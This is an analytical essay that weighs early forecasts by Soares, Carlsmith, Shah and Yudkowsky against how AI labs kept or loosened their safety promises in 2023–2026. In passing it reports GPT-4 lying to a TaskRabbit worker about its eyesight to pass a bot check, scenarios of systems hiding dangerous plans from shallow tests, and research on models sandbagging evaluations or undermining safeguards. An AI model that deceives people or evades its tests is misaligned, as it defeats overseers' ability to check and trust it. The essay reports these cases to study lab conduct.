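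Soares expected the last stretch before powerful AI, which he called the endgame, to be a mess. In one of his examples, a lab finds that its system is drawing up plans to kill all humans, so it retrains the system until the plans stop appearing. Outsiders warn that this has only hidden the behaviour from the lab's shallow tests, but the lab goes ahead anyway. The people inside the lab who worry about such flaws have little influence and can only protest while their colleagues build something hopelessly misaligned. In another example, a lab knows that its system is unsafe, but a government has a copy and is already using it recklessly, so the lab decides that releasing its own version is the smaller risk.

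He thought the people in charge would feel cornered and would persuade themselves that things looked fine. He predicted that the future would be more like *Catch-22*, where everyone bungles, than *Saving Private Ryan*, where people dutifully carry out a clear purpose. His evidence was the 2016 elections and the world's response to the coronavirus.

Carlsmith agreed that those were instructive, and he could easily imagine the example of the government with a copy. But he doubted the first scene. If Hassabis or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, literally saw an AI planning to kill everyone, he expected a "substantially bigger freak-out" than a decision to retrain it. He was less sure what they would do about subtler signs, and said it would also depend on the kind of race they were in.

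Carlsmith also expected long delays between building an advanced system and using it widely, as had happened with electricity and self-driving cars. He attributed this to regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology more than to any special sense of responsibility. He thought even incompetence might help, because the public sometimes overreacts to small accidents.

This led them to disagree about warning shots, meaning AI disasters bad enough to frighten people but not to end civilization. Soares pointed out that the pandemic had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risk, and he predicted that governments would still fail to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He added that only a handful of academics wanted that research, whereas huge businesses would defend AI. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling,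 but he also pointed to the strong public reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed fifty million people, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares conceded that such a disaster might change things, but he didn't expect an AI to be able to do that much harm without being able to do more.

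Carlsmith suggested turning the disagreement about the world's competence into specific predictions, such as what people would do if they saw an AI system trying to kill someone. A list of such predictions, with probabilities, would have been useful by 2025.

### What Soares's numbers cover

Soares gave no probabilities for his own scenes, but he did for the three premises into which Carlsmith had divided the path to catastrophe by 2070. He put 85% on powerful planning systems becoming feasible, 95% on safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy, and 95% on the unsafe systems disempowering humanity. His overall estimate was about 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

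The second figure depends most on lab conduct, but it combines the difficulty of alignment with people's willingness to deploy a faulty system. Soares didn't say how much each contributed. He explained that the premise could be true even if alignment weren't extraordinarily hard, because alignment would only have to take longer than the time between the first team building AGI and someone else deploying it. His pessimism about alignment rested partly on his belief that civilization was incapable of the huge coordination effort he thought was needed to lengthen that time.

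His figures also limit how much bad conduct could have raised his estimate. The 85% is his probability that the technology arrives by 2070. If it does, his other two figures combine to about 90%, so even the worst conduct could add only about ten points. Good conduct could have lowered his estimate much more, but he didn't say how much of it he would need to see.

When Soares tried a six-step version of the argument, his figures multiplied to about 69% instead of 77%. He blamed a general fault in such calculations. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%, which gives 12.5% after three steps and about 1.5% after six, whatever the subject. He also said the steps are probably linked, so the later ones become more likely if the early ones come true. Carlsmith agreed and suggested "general civilizational incompetence" as one possible link. If he was right,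 a careless lab is evidence about more than one step, because it suggests that people will deploy faulty systems and perhaps also that they will handle the consequences badly.

Soares came closest to giving lab conduct its own probability. He sketched a case in which survival might require at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that approached alignment seriously and competently. Someone might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make survival only 22.5% likely, but he said explicitly that these were not his figures. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, since even a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem.

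Soares's forecast also matches the record of 2023–2025 only loosely because he was describing how people would treat systems capable of wiping out humanity, and the labs in those years were releasing much weaker ones. A company that cuts corners on a chatbot might be more careful with something deadly, or it might be less careful because it has more to gain. His scene about internal critics fits best, given how many safety staff left, but he named no lab or date in it.

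### The case for expecting care

Shah had been much more hopeful two years earlier. He guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without further help from those worried about it. He called the figure extremely rough, and Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, described it as unusually large.

Shah's main reason was that AI would develop gradually. Systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would learn from the small failures. He thought they would fix the underlying problem rather than just patch the surface and redeploy, though he knew others would disagree on this point. The lab in Soares's scenario does what Shah expected researchers not to do, retraining its system until the plans stop showing. Cotra's Magma does much the same when it penalizes a failed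 takeover.

Shah gave the example of fairness, where someone noticed that AI systems were treating groups of people unfairly and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and he thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. By his standard, then, a lab could responsibly release a model with known faults as long as it was seriously working on them. This makes his forecast harder to refute with examples of imperfect releases.

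He was more specific about deception. If an AI system deliberately hid information, he expected people to notice and investigate. He would be very surprised if an AI deceived humanity into extinction without anyone first catching an earlier system in a smaller deception. The labs' later studies of deception in their own models fit this prediction reasonably well, but he expected researchers to fix the problem as well as find it.

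Shah gave no probability that researchers would be careful, but his overall risk estimate of 10% limits what it could have been. Suppose he had thought extinction 50% likely if researchers merely patched over problems. He could then have given patching at most a 20% chance, because half of 20% already accounts for the full 10%. Learning that labs patch over problems would have raised his estimate from 10% to 50%. If he had thought patching only slightly dangerous, he could have considered it likely, and learning that labs do it would have raised his estimate less.

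He also said in advance that historical studies of how people had dealt with new technologies, or analyses of how AI researchers handled problems, might change his mind. He called the second topic an important point of disagreement. His statement is probably the clearest sign in any of these texts that lab conduct could count as new evidence. But he worried more about a sudden jump in AI capability. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, which would leave researchers little time to learn from anything.

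Another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, writing in 2022, thought its breakdown of the risk would bias readers towards low estimates. Carlsmith's premises encouraged readers to ask whether some particular system would cause a disaster. The reviewer thought they should ask whether the world would ever reach a point where no developer would deploy a dangerous system, which is much harder to achieve. The reviewer put the risk at about 30% on Carlsmith's premises, and the risk of any AI catastrophe at 35–40%. Someone who reasons this way can expect some developer to be careless without having an opinion about OpenAI or Anthropic, and might learn little from either company's lapses.

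### Yudkowsky's standard for a lab

*Six Dimensions* would have been a fair candidate for the early written prediction by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz's commenter was looking for. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like, but he didn't post it until 30 May 2022. It therefore shows what he thought in 2017, though most outsiders couldn't have learned from it until it was posted.

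He had been complaining that "there is no good guy group in AGI", meaning that a researcher who wanted to help humanity had no project worth joining. His six requirements were trustworthy command, the ability to keep discoveries secret, strong security, a commitment to the common good, a proper understanding of how hard alignment is, and enough resources to stay ahead of less careful rivals. He graded performance on each. A project's security earned the lowest grade, "token", if random people couldn't wander through the building, and the next grade if your little brother couldn't steal the code. Security was adequate only if a major government couldn't quietly steal the code without unusual effort.

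He worried most about how well projects understood alignment. He would grade a project adequate only if everyone on it expected the work to be terrifically hard and dangerous, and a technical lead with rare abilities had almost unlimited authority over it. He judged that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was anywhere near this standard. OpenAI did better safety research than DeepMind but was further behind on several of the other requirements.

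Yudkowsky also predicted that if someone persuaded another rich person, company or government to start an AGI project, it would fail on this point unless something extraordinary happened. He said that if he wanted to get a serious contender out of OpenAI, he would start a separate organization with whichever OpenAI researchers could pass screening. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, though he probably would not call it adequate.

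*Six Dimensions* is detailed and mostly easy to date, but it gives no probability of catastrophe and is more an assessment of labs in 2017 than a forecast of what they would do next. Its standard is also so high that it hardly distinguishes between the labs people later argued about. A lab could run every promised test at full length and still be inadequate by Yudkowsky's standard. If he was already sure that every lab would fail, a shortened test in 2024 gave him almost no new evidence.

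His remarks about corporate promises were close to what he would say in 2026. He said that publishing a mission statement about moral humility doesn't commit a lab to the common good, and that naive observers can't tell useful caution from executives "making empty statements about risk and safety". But he didn't predict that a lab would make a binding promise to stop and then withdraw it.

In April 2022, Yudkowsky put his general pessimism more strongly in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". The post was partly an April Fools' joke, but the pessimism was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to it, summarizes his first claim as saying that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. In June he followed this with MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he described as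 a "poorly organized list of individual rants" about why AGI will kill people. In it, he calls it too difficult to get any significant chance of there being survivors at all. But he adds that the problem is not impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

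That remark suggests he thought people mainly lacked knowledge, and he had been more direct elsewhere. When someone asked him in an online discussion from the same period whether his grim outlook was mainly due to technical or social difficulties, he answered that it was technical ones. He said that even if the social situation improved enormously, a few well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone.

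So lab conduct could raise his estimate only a little, because he expected the labs to be inadequate and also thought that better ones would probably not save anybody. Only the first belief is a prediction about how labs would behave. Someone can hold the second while knowing nothing about the labs, and their estimate will stay the same whatever the labs do.

### How much had they priced in?

By 2022, anyone who followed these debates should have expected AI companies to compete. OpenAI had warned about a race, Yudkowsky thought one was under way, and Cotra expected most developers to feel pressure to join in. But forecasters disagreed about whether companies would put caution ahead of competition once a danger became obvious. Shah thought they would, Carlsmith thought they might if the danger was blatant enough, and Soares thought they would not.

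Forecasters could hardly have predicted some of the specific failures. The labs didn't publish their safety frameworks until 2023, so nobody in 2021 could have forecast that one of them would loosen its framework. But forecasters could have predicted that labs would abandon voluntary promises, and OpenAI's Charter contained an obvious example. A probability that OpenAI would drop that promise by a given year would have been easy to score. Soares instead described the sort of disorder he expected, and Yudkowsky described how far the labs fell short of his ideal.

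Forecasts of good conduct are no better documented than forecasts of lapses. Some were fairly specific: Shah expected people to investigate deception, and Carlsmith expected blatantly hostile plans to frighten lab leaders. But neither foresaw that competing companies would publish graded precautions for their own models, and Soares gave no sign of expecting it either. A pessimist who claims to have expected the labs' lapses should also be able to say how much of this restraint they expected.

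## Where did the labs fall short of what they had promised?

Soares and Yudkowsky described the failings they expected so broadly that almost any lapse could seem to fit. The labs' own promises make a better test because they set out in advance what each lab should do. The cases from 2023–2025 vary in how specific the promise was and how strong the evidence is that the lab broke it. In some cases the lab published both the old rule and the new one, while in others outsiders have to rely on anonymous sources.

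How much each case reveals about a lab again depends on how likely a careful lab would have been to do the same.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, which comes mostly from scarce specialized chips.

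OpenAI's promise was narrower than people often remember. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so if its supply later quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of the new total. OpenAI promised this computing power for the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, although it called the new team its "chief basic research bet".

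OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Teams could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests, even though its total was far below the promised level. The sources feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote under his own name when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage but doesn't show how large it was.

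OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They described an approach to safety based more on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about future ones. This approach may explain why the company's priorities changed, but not why leaders refused the requests while the promise was still in effect.

OpenAI's best defence is that nobody could prove a breach so early. One source said the team never learned how the company would count the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI also moved the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a case for this but acknowledged that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

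In April 2026, the New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the team had received only about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Even if the promise meant only 5% a year, OpenAI's total computing power would have had to grow at least two and a half times in ten months for a 2% share to meet it.

Reports from unnamed sources deserve some discount, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab that gives in to competition has a 50% chance of depriving its safety team of computing power, and a careful lab has a 10% chance. If outsiders could confirm from the accounts that a lab had done this, the likelihood ratio would be five. But they see only a news report, which we can suppose appears 80% of the time when a lab has deprived the team and 10% of the time when it hasn't, perhaps because unhappy staff exaggerate. The report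 then has a 45% chance of appearing if the lab is giving in to competition and a 17% chance if it is careful, so the ratio falls to about 2.6. A false report is less likely when the source is named. If that lowers the 10% to 2%, the ratio rises to just over four.

The real ratio is probably fairly high. A careful lab might well make a vague promise or reorganize a team, but it would be much less likely to keep refusing requests from a safety team that had received far less than its promised share.

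### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days. Its sources were eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and days for o3, released in April 2025. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the lab should be getting more cautious instead of less.

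OpenAI's safety framework set no minimum length for testing, so a short test did not by itself break a rule. The company answered that automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the report, OpenAI gave a similar reason in its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), writing that it was releasing models more often and needed "scalable evaluations" to keep up. These are automated tests for signs that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Slower "deep dives", which can involve outside experts, then check whether the automated tests are measuring the right things.

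A careful lab would also automate testing. One model's six months of testing is a weak baseline, and a modest update to a familiar model needs fewer new checks than a major advance does. But automation helps most with dangers that people already know how to test for. TechBriefly also repeats a claim that GPT-4's concerning capabilities were found only after two months of testing. If so, a week of the same testing would have missed them.

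OpenAI also offers a broader defence in *How we think about safety and alignment*, arguing that nobody can foresee every problem from theory, so it tests models partly by releasing them in steps and learning from how they behave in the world. This approach makes sense while failures are small enough to learn from, which was also Shah's reason for optimism in 2019, but it gives no protection against a failure that nobody can undo.

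More tellingly, OpenAI seems to have skipped tests it had said it would run. It said in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that it would test ordinary models and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse". Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow subject. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and fine-tuning shows how much a determined misuser might get out of it.

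The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions only of older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, its early 2025 model, mentions a fine-tuned result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models. Anyone can check that report, so this evidence doesn't depend on the newspaper's eight unnamed sources. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement to fine-tune models for testing. That was true of the industry, but OpenAI had set the requirement for itself.

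The sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes gave testers a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. If so, testing the checkpoints instead made little difference, but outsiders have no way to check.

The shorter schedule is weak evidence on its own, since a careful lab with good automation might also have adopted one. The missing tests are stronger evidence, because automation is a reason to run tests faster, not to skip them, and OpenAI had already explained in 2023 why they mattered.

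### The rewritten Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published both versions of its framework, so nobody has to rely on leaks to see what changed.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing risky models | Only models scoring "medium" or below after safeguards "can be deployed" | Models with High capability can go out once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Fine-tuned tests | Tests on versions trained for the particular misuse | Depends on expected access, for instance "if the weights will be released" |
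| Persuasion and manipulation | A tracked risk with four levels | Outside the framework; OpenAI relies on usage rules and monitoring |
| Unsafe release by a rival | No such clause | OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" |

OpenAI's rule on releasing risky models changed less than it seems. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could have passed under either version. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his comparison of the two versions. He still considers the revision a retreat, because OpenAI has now described the safeguards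 it would rely on and he thinks they are inadequate.

The old thresholds may not have offered much protection either. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2023 version, called the framework's publication a good day for AI safety. An addition a day later raised the worry that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching the "critical" level in any category.

Several revisions look like ordinary learning, and a careful lab would probably have made similar ones. OpenAI began tracking nuclear and radiological risks less closely, arguing that a bomb requires scarce materials and classified knowledge. Mowshowitz found this acceptable, and he thought the new biological and chemical thresholds were better than the old ones. OpenAI also added research on whether models deliberately do badly in safety tests or undermine the safeguards placed on them.

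Experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework. The framework now covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria. A safety researcher at another organization told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a chemical or biological attack. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Mowshowitz objected that society may be unable to correct the harm afterwards, because people who have been manipulated may not want to. Given this disagreement, the decision reveals little about OpenAI's motives.

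The change to fine-tuned tests is more revealing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated. In its list of changes, OpenAI presented the new approach to bringing out a model's full abilities as added detail. Mowshowitz warns that the list is incomplete. A careful lab might drop an expensive test, but it would probably say so and explain why. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI had stopped running these tests on its newest models before it removed the requirement, so it changed the rule to fit what it was already doing.

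The clause about rivals drew the most criticism. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a highly dangerous system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

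The reasoning behind the clause is that a lab should care about how much danger it adds. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model prevents little. Mowshowitz thought the clause might even improve incentives, because OpenAI would have to draw attention to the reckless lab. He wanted OpenAI to name that lab and let a trusted outsider compare the two, since otherwise each could claim that the other was behaving worse.

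Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". If every lab promises only to be somewhat safer than the worst one, a single reckless release can lower the standard for all of them. Two poorly guarded models may also be more dangerous than one, because a trick that fails on one may work on the other. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the overall risk had increased.

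OpenAI did not lower any safeguards by writing the clause, and a careful lab that had thought about races between labs might have written something similar, with the same conditions. The clause is therefore only modest evidence of carelessness. It is much better evidence that outsiders could not count on OpenAI to keep its requirements if a rival ignored them.

### Reports that came late or not at all

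A lab usually publishes a safety report, called a system card or model card, describing how it tested a new model and what it found. In 2023, leading labs promised the White House they would publish such reports for significant new models, and they made similar commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Shaokyi Amdo, a spokesperson, told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (reproduced in AllSides, 2025). The next day, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". Whether OpenAI kept its word therefore depends on whether GPT-4.1 counts as a frontier model.

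The defence is plausible, because OpenAI had already published findings on stronger reasoning models and GPT-4.1's gains were mainly in programming. Under the revised framework, a smaller update needs new tests only if its abilities increase unexpectedly, and a group of OpenAI's own leaders decides doubtful cases. But a lab that defines "frontier" itself can decide how much its promises cover. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of the word as an excuse not to publish.

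OpenAI also listed six earlier releases for which it had published findings, including GPT-4o and a research tool called deep research. Users had access to deep research for several weeks, and to GPT-4o for almost three months, before the reports on them appeared.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google had labeled the March version experimental and so believed that a report was not yet due. But the public was already using the model, and Fortune reported that the delay broke promises the company had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

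Nobody disputes that these reports were late or missing, but it is harder to say why. Writing up test results takes little work compared with the testing itself, so a missing report suggests either that the tests were limited or that publishing was a low priority. A three-week delay could also come from ordinary disorganization, which affects careful labs too. The delays are therefore stronger evidence that the labs lacked openness than that they lacked caution.

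Poor disclosure makes it harder to judge whether the labs kept their other promises. According to City AM, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. That has begun to change, and OpenAI has since published a document explaining how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union.

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, was late with the framework itself. At Seoul, it had joined fifteen other companies in promising to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It released a draft in time, but the draft covered only future models, and xAI gave itself three months to produce a revised version. It missed that deadline in May, launched its Grok 4 model in July, and published the finished framework on 20 August.

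In xAI's favour, it was younger than its rivals and was a little over three months late with one document. But few promises by any lab were easier to keep. Keeping this one would not have delayed a model or lost xAI a customer, so competition hardly explains the delay, and low priority explains it better. The delay is evidence about xAI in particular, and people who already thought it the least careful of the big labs learned little from it.

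### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR, helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. Outsiders who saw safety frameworks as a compromise cared most about this commitment.

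The promise already had exceptions. Anthropic said in an October 2024 revision that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. When OpenAI added its clause about rivals six months later, it was therefore following a precedent set by the lab that many outsiders considered the most careful.

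Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025. In March, it mostly added detail, including a new threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons and separate thresholds for models that could speed up AI research. In May, it narrowed the security standard for the third of its AI Safety Levels so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the systems holding the model. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

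Stopping a trusted and capable employee from stealing is one of the hardest problems in security, and even intelligence agencies sometimes fail at it. A lab that set the standard before knowing what was feasible might reasonably correct it. Anthropic also applied the stricter level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model required it.

The timing looks worse, because a lab that was fitting its rules to whatever it had managed to do would likely revise a rule just before it first applied. But a careful lab would also examine a standard most closely when it was about to use it. The timing is therefore some evidence for the critics' view, but not proof.

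Anthropic's promise to stop lasted until 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the old structure with safety roadmaps, which set out its goals, and regular reports on the risks from its models.

The new condition removes most of the old promise's value. At most one lab can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does. Anthropic would therefore be least likely to pause when competition was fiercest, which is when people most wanted it to keep the promise.

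Anthropic's best argument is that a lab that stops alone may only let less careful developers take the lead. If so, a policy it will follow is better than a pledge it would break, and regular risk reports may be more useful to outsiders than a promised pause that never happens. Critics can reply that Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it also had competitors. Instead, it made a pledge that earned it trust from researchers and officials for more than two years, then dropped the pledge once keeping it meant giving up more.

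Version 3.0 shows a voluntary promise failing under competition between labs. It is weak evidence about whether the people in charge were careful, since careful people who had concluded that pausing alone was useless would have done the same. It also came too late to justify anyone's change of mind in 2025.

### What would a careful lab also have done?

Altman has defended his changes of position in general terms. The Decoder quotes him as saying that some people want a leader who is sure of what they think and sticks with it, but that AI is a field "where things change extremely quickly". This is a reasonable defence of changes to the 2023 policies, because the labs wrote them before anyone had much experience of testing for catastrophic risks and needed to revise them as they learned more.

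If the labs had revised their rules only because they were learning, though, they would probably have tightened burdensome rules about as often as they loosened them. In the cases here, they tightened mostly by adding better definitions, new categories and more documents. The rules they loosened were mostly ones that would have used up chips, required difficult tests or delayed a release. This is the critics' strongest argument, because an innocent explanation for each change doesn't account for the pattern. It would be stronger if someone had counted every revision at every lab, since critics naturally collect the ones that look bad.

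The labs' strongest reply is that their models did not yet need the precautions they cut back on. In its revised framework, OpenAI said that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It released o3 the next day. According to its safety report, its safety advisory group found that the model had not reached the High threshold in any tracked category. But the labs based these judgements partly on the tests that critics said they were rushing.

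Outsiders may also have overvalued some promises from the start. According to Tech Brew, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the main safety demand of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was that OpenAI preserve its Charter promise to assist a safer rival. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger with such a rival. Anyone who read the Charter without knowing about the veto would have thought OpenAI more likely to keep the promise than it was.

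The cases are not independent either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Financial Times report, GPT-4.1 and the revised Preparedness Framework all came within about three weeks in March and April 2025. Three of the four concerned OpenAI, and the newspaper's sources blamed pressure from the same few rivals. Dan could reasonably raise his estimate after the first of these, but he should treat the rest mainly as further detail about one company in a hurry. He can learn more from the Superalignment pledge, because OpenAI failed to keep it a year earlier, under different circumstances. He can also learn something from Anthropic's case, since he might have expected that lab to behave differently.

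## Where did the labs behave better than pessimists had expected?

The labs also gave forecasters several reasons to worry less between 2023 and 2025. For instance, they let outsiders examine unreleased models and sometimes paid for safeguards before anyone had shown that a model needed them. As with the lapses, each case is weaker evidence if a careless lab would probably have done the same.

### GPT-4's six months

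OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model before the launch. It brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, to look for dangerous behaviour, and used their findings to retrain the model. By OpenAI's own measurements, the finished model complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

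OpenAI wrote that a race between labs could lower safety standards, and gave this as one reason it spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. It also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of releasing the model would affect such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI did not wait that long, but it published the prediction.

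OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather money and other resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. OpenAI published the episode even though it reflected badly on GPT-4. Shah had predicted in 2019 that people would catch AI systems in small deceptions before large ones, and this was an early example.

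The outside testing was more limited than it sounded. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the final version, which improved on some of the weaknesses that had limited earlier versions. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says nobody should describe this work, or a similar exercise with Anthropic's Claude, as an audit. Both were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to release.

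Some of the six months' work might also have happened anyway. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* describes it as making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned", and much of the training that does this also makes a model more pleasant to use. Microsoft was already running a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in February 2023. OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by waiting, because it had launched ChatGPT with a weaker model in November 2022 and had no close rival. By 2025, when it reportedly tested o3 for only days, it had several. A forecaster who thinks labs are careful when they lose little by it would have expected both GPT-4's long testing period and o3's short one.

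### Warnings and promises

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies seldom tell the public that their industry might kill everyone. But the statement didn't commit the signatories to any action, and Yudkowsky had written in 2017 about executives who make empty statements about risk. A lab might also sign to impress recruits or to gain influence over later regulations.

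The companies promised more in July, when seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangers (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover GPT-4.

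Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required the frameworks, and neither Soares nor Carlsmith had predicted them.

In late 2023, the British government asked AI companies to describe their policies before its AI Safety Summit. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, Soares judged that none of the policies was close to adequate, but that some were importantly better than others. He also thought most of the companies were doing better than "sheer denial of the primary risks", though he wasn't saying that they had surprised him.

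The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were the strictest on paper. The signatories, sixteen at first and later twenty, agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. All were supposed to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not, including all three Chinese signatories.

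Government testers also gained access that ARC had lacked. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. The US institute and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. The labs still decided when to release the models.

Outside reviews also became more public. In 2023, METR's staff had no right to tell outsiders what they found. In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities.

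*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. This should reassure anyone who had expected governments to do nothing, but it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's caution than if the company had offered that time without being asked.

### Precautions before proof

Anthropic applied its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because, it said, it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic had reported earlier that year that a prototype increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and slightly increased how often the model refused harmless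 requests.

OpenAI did something similar in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

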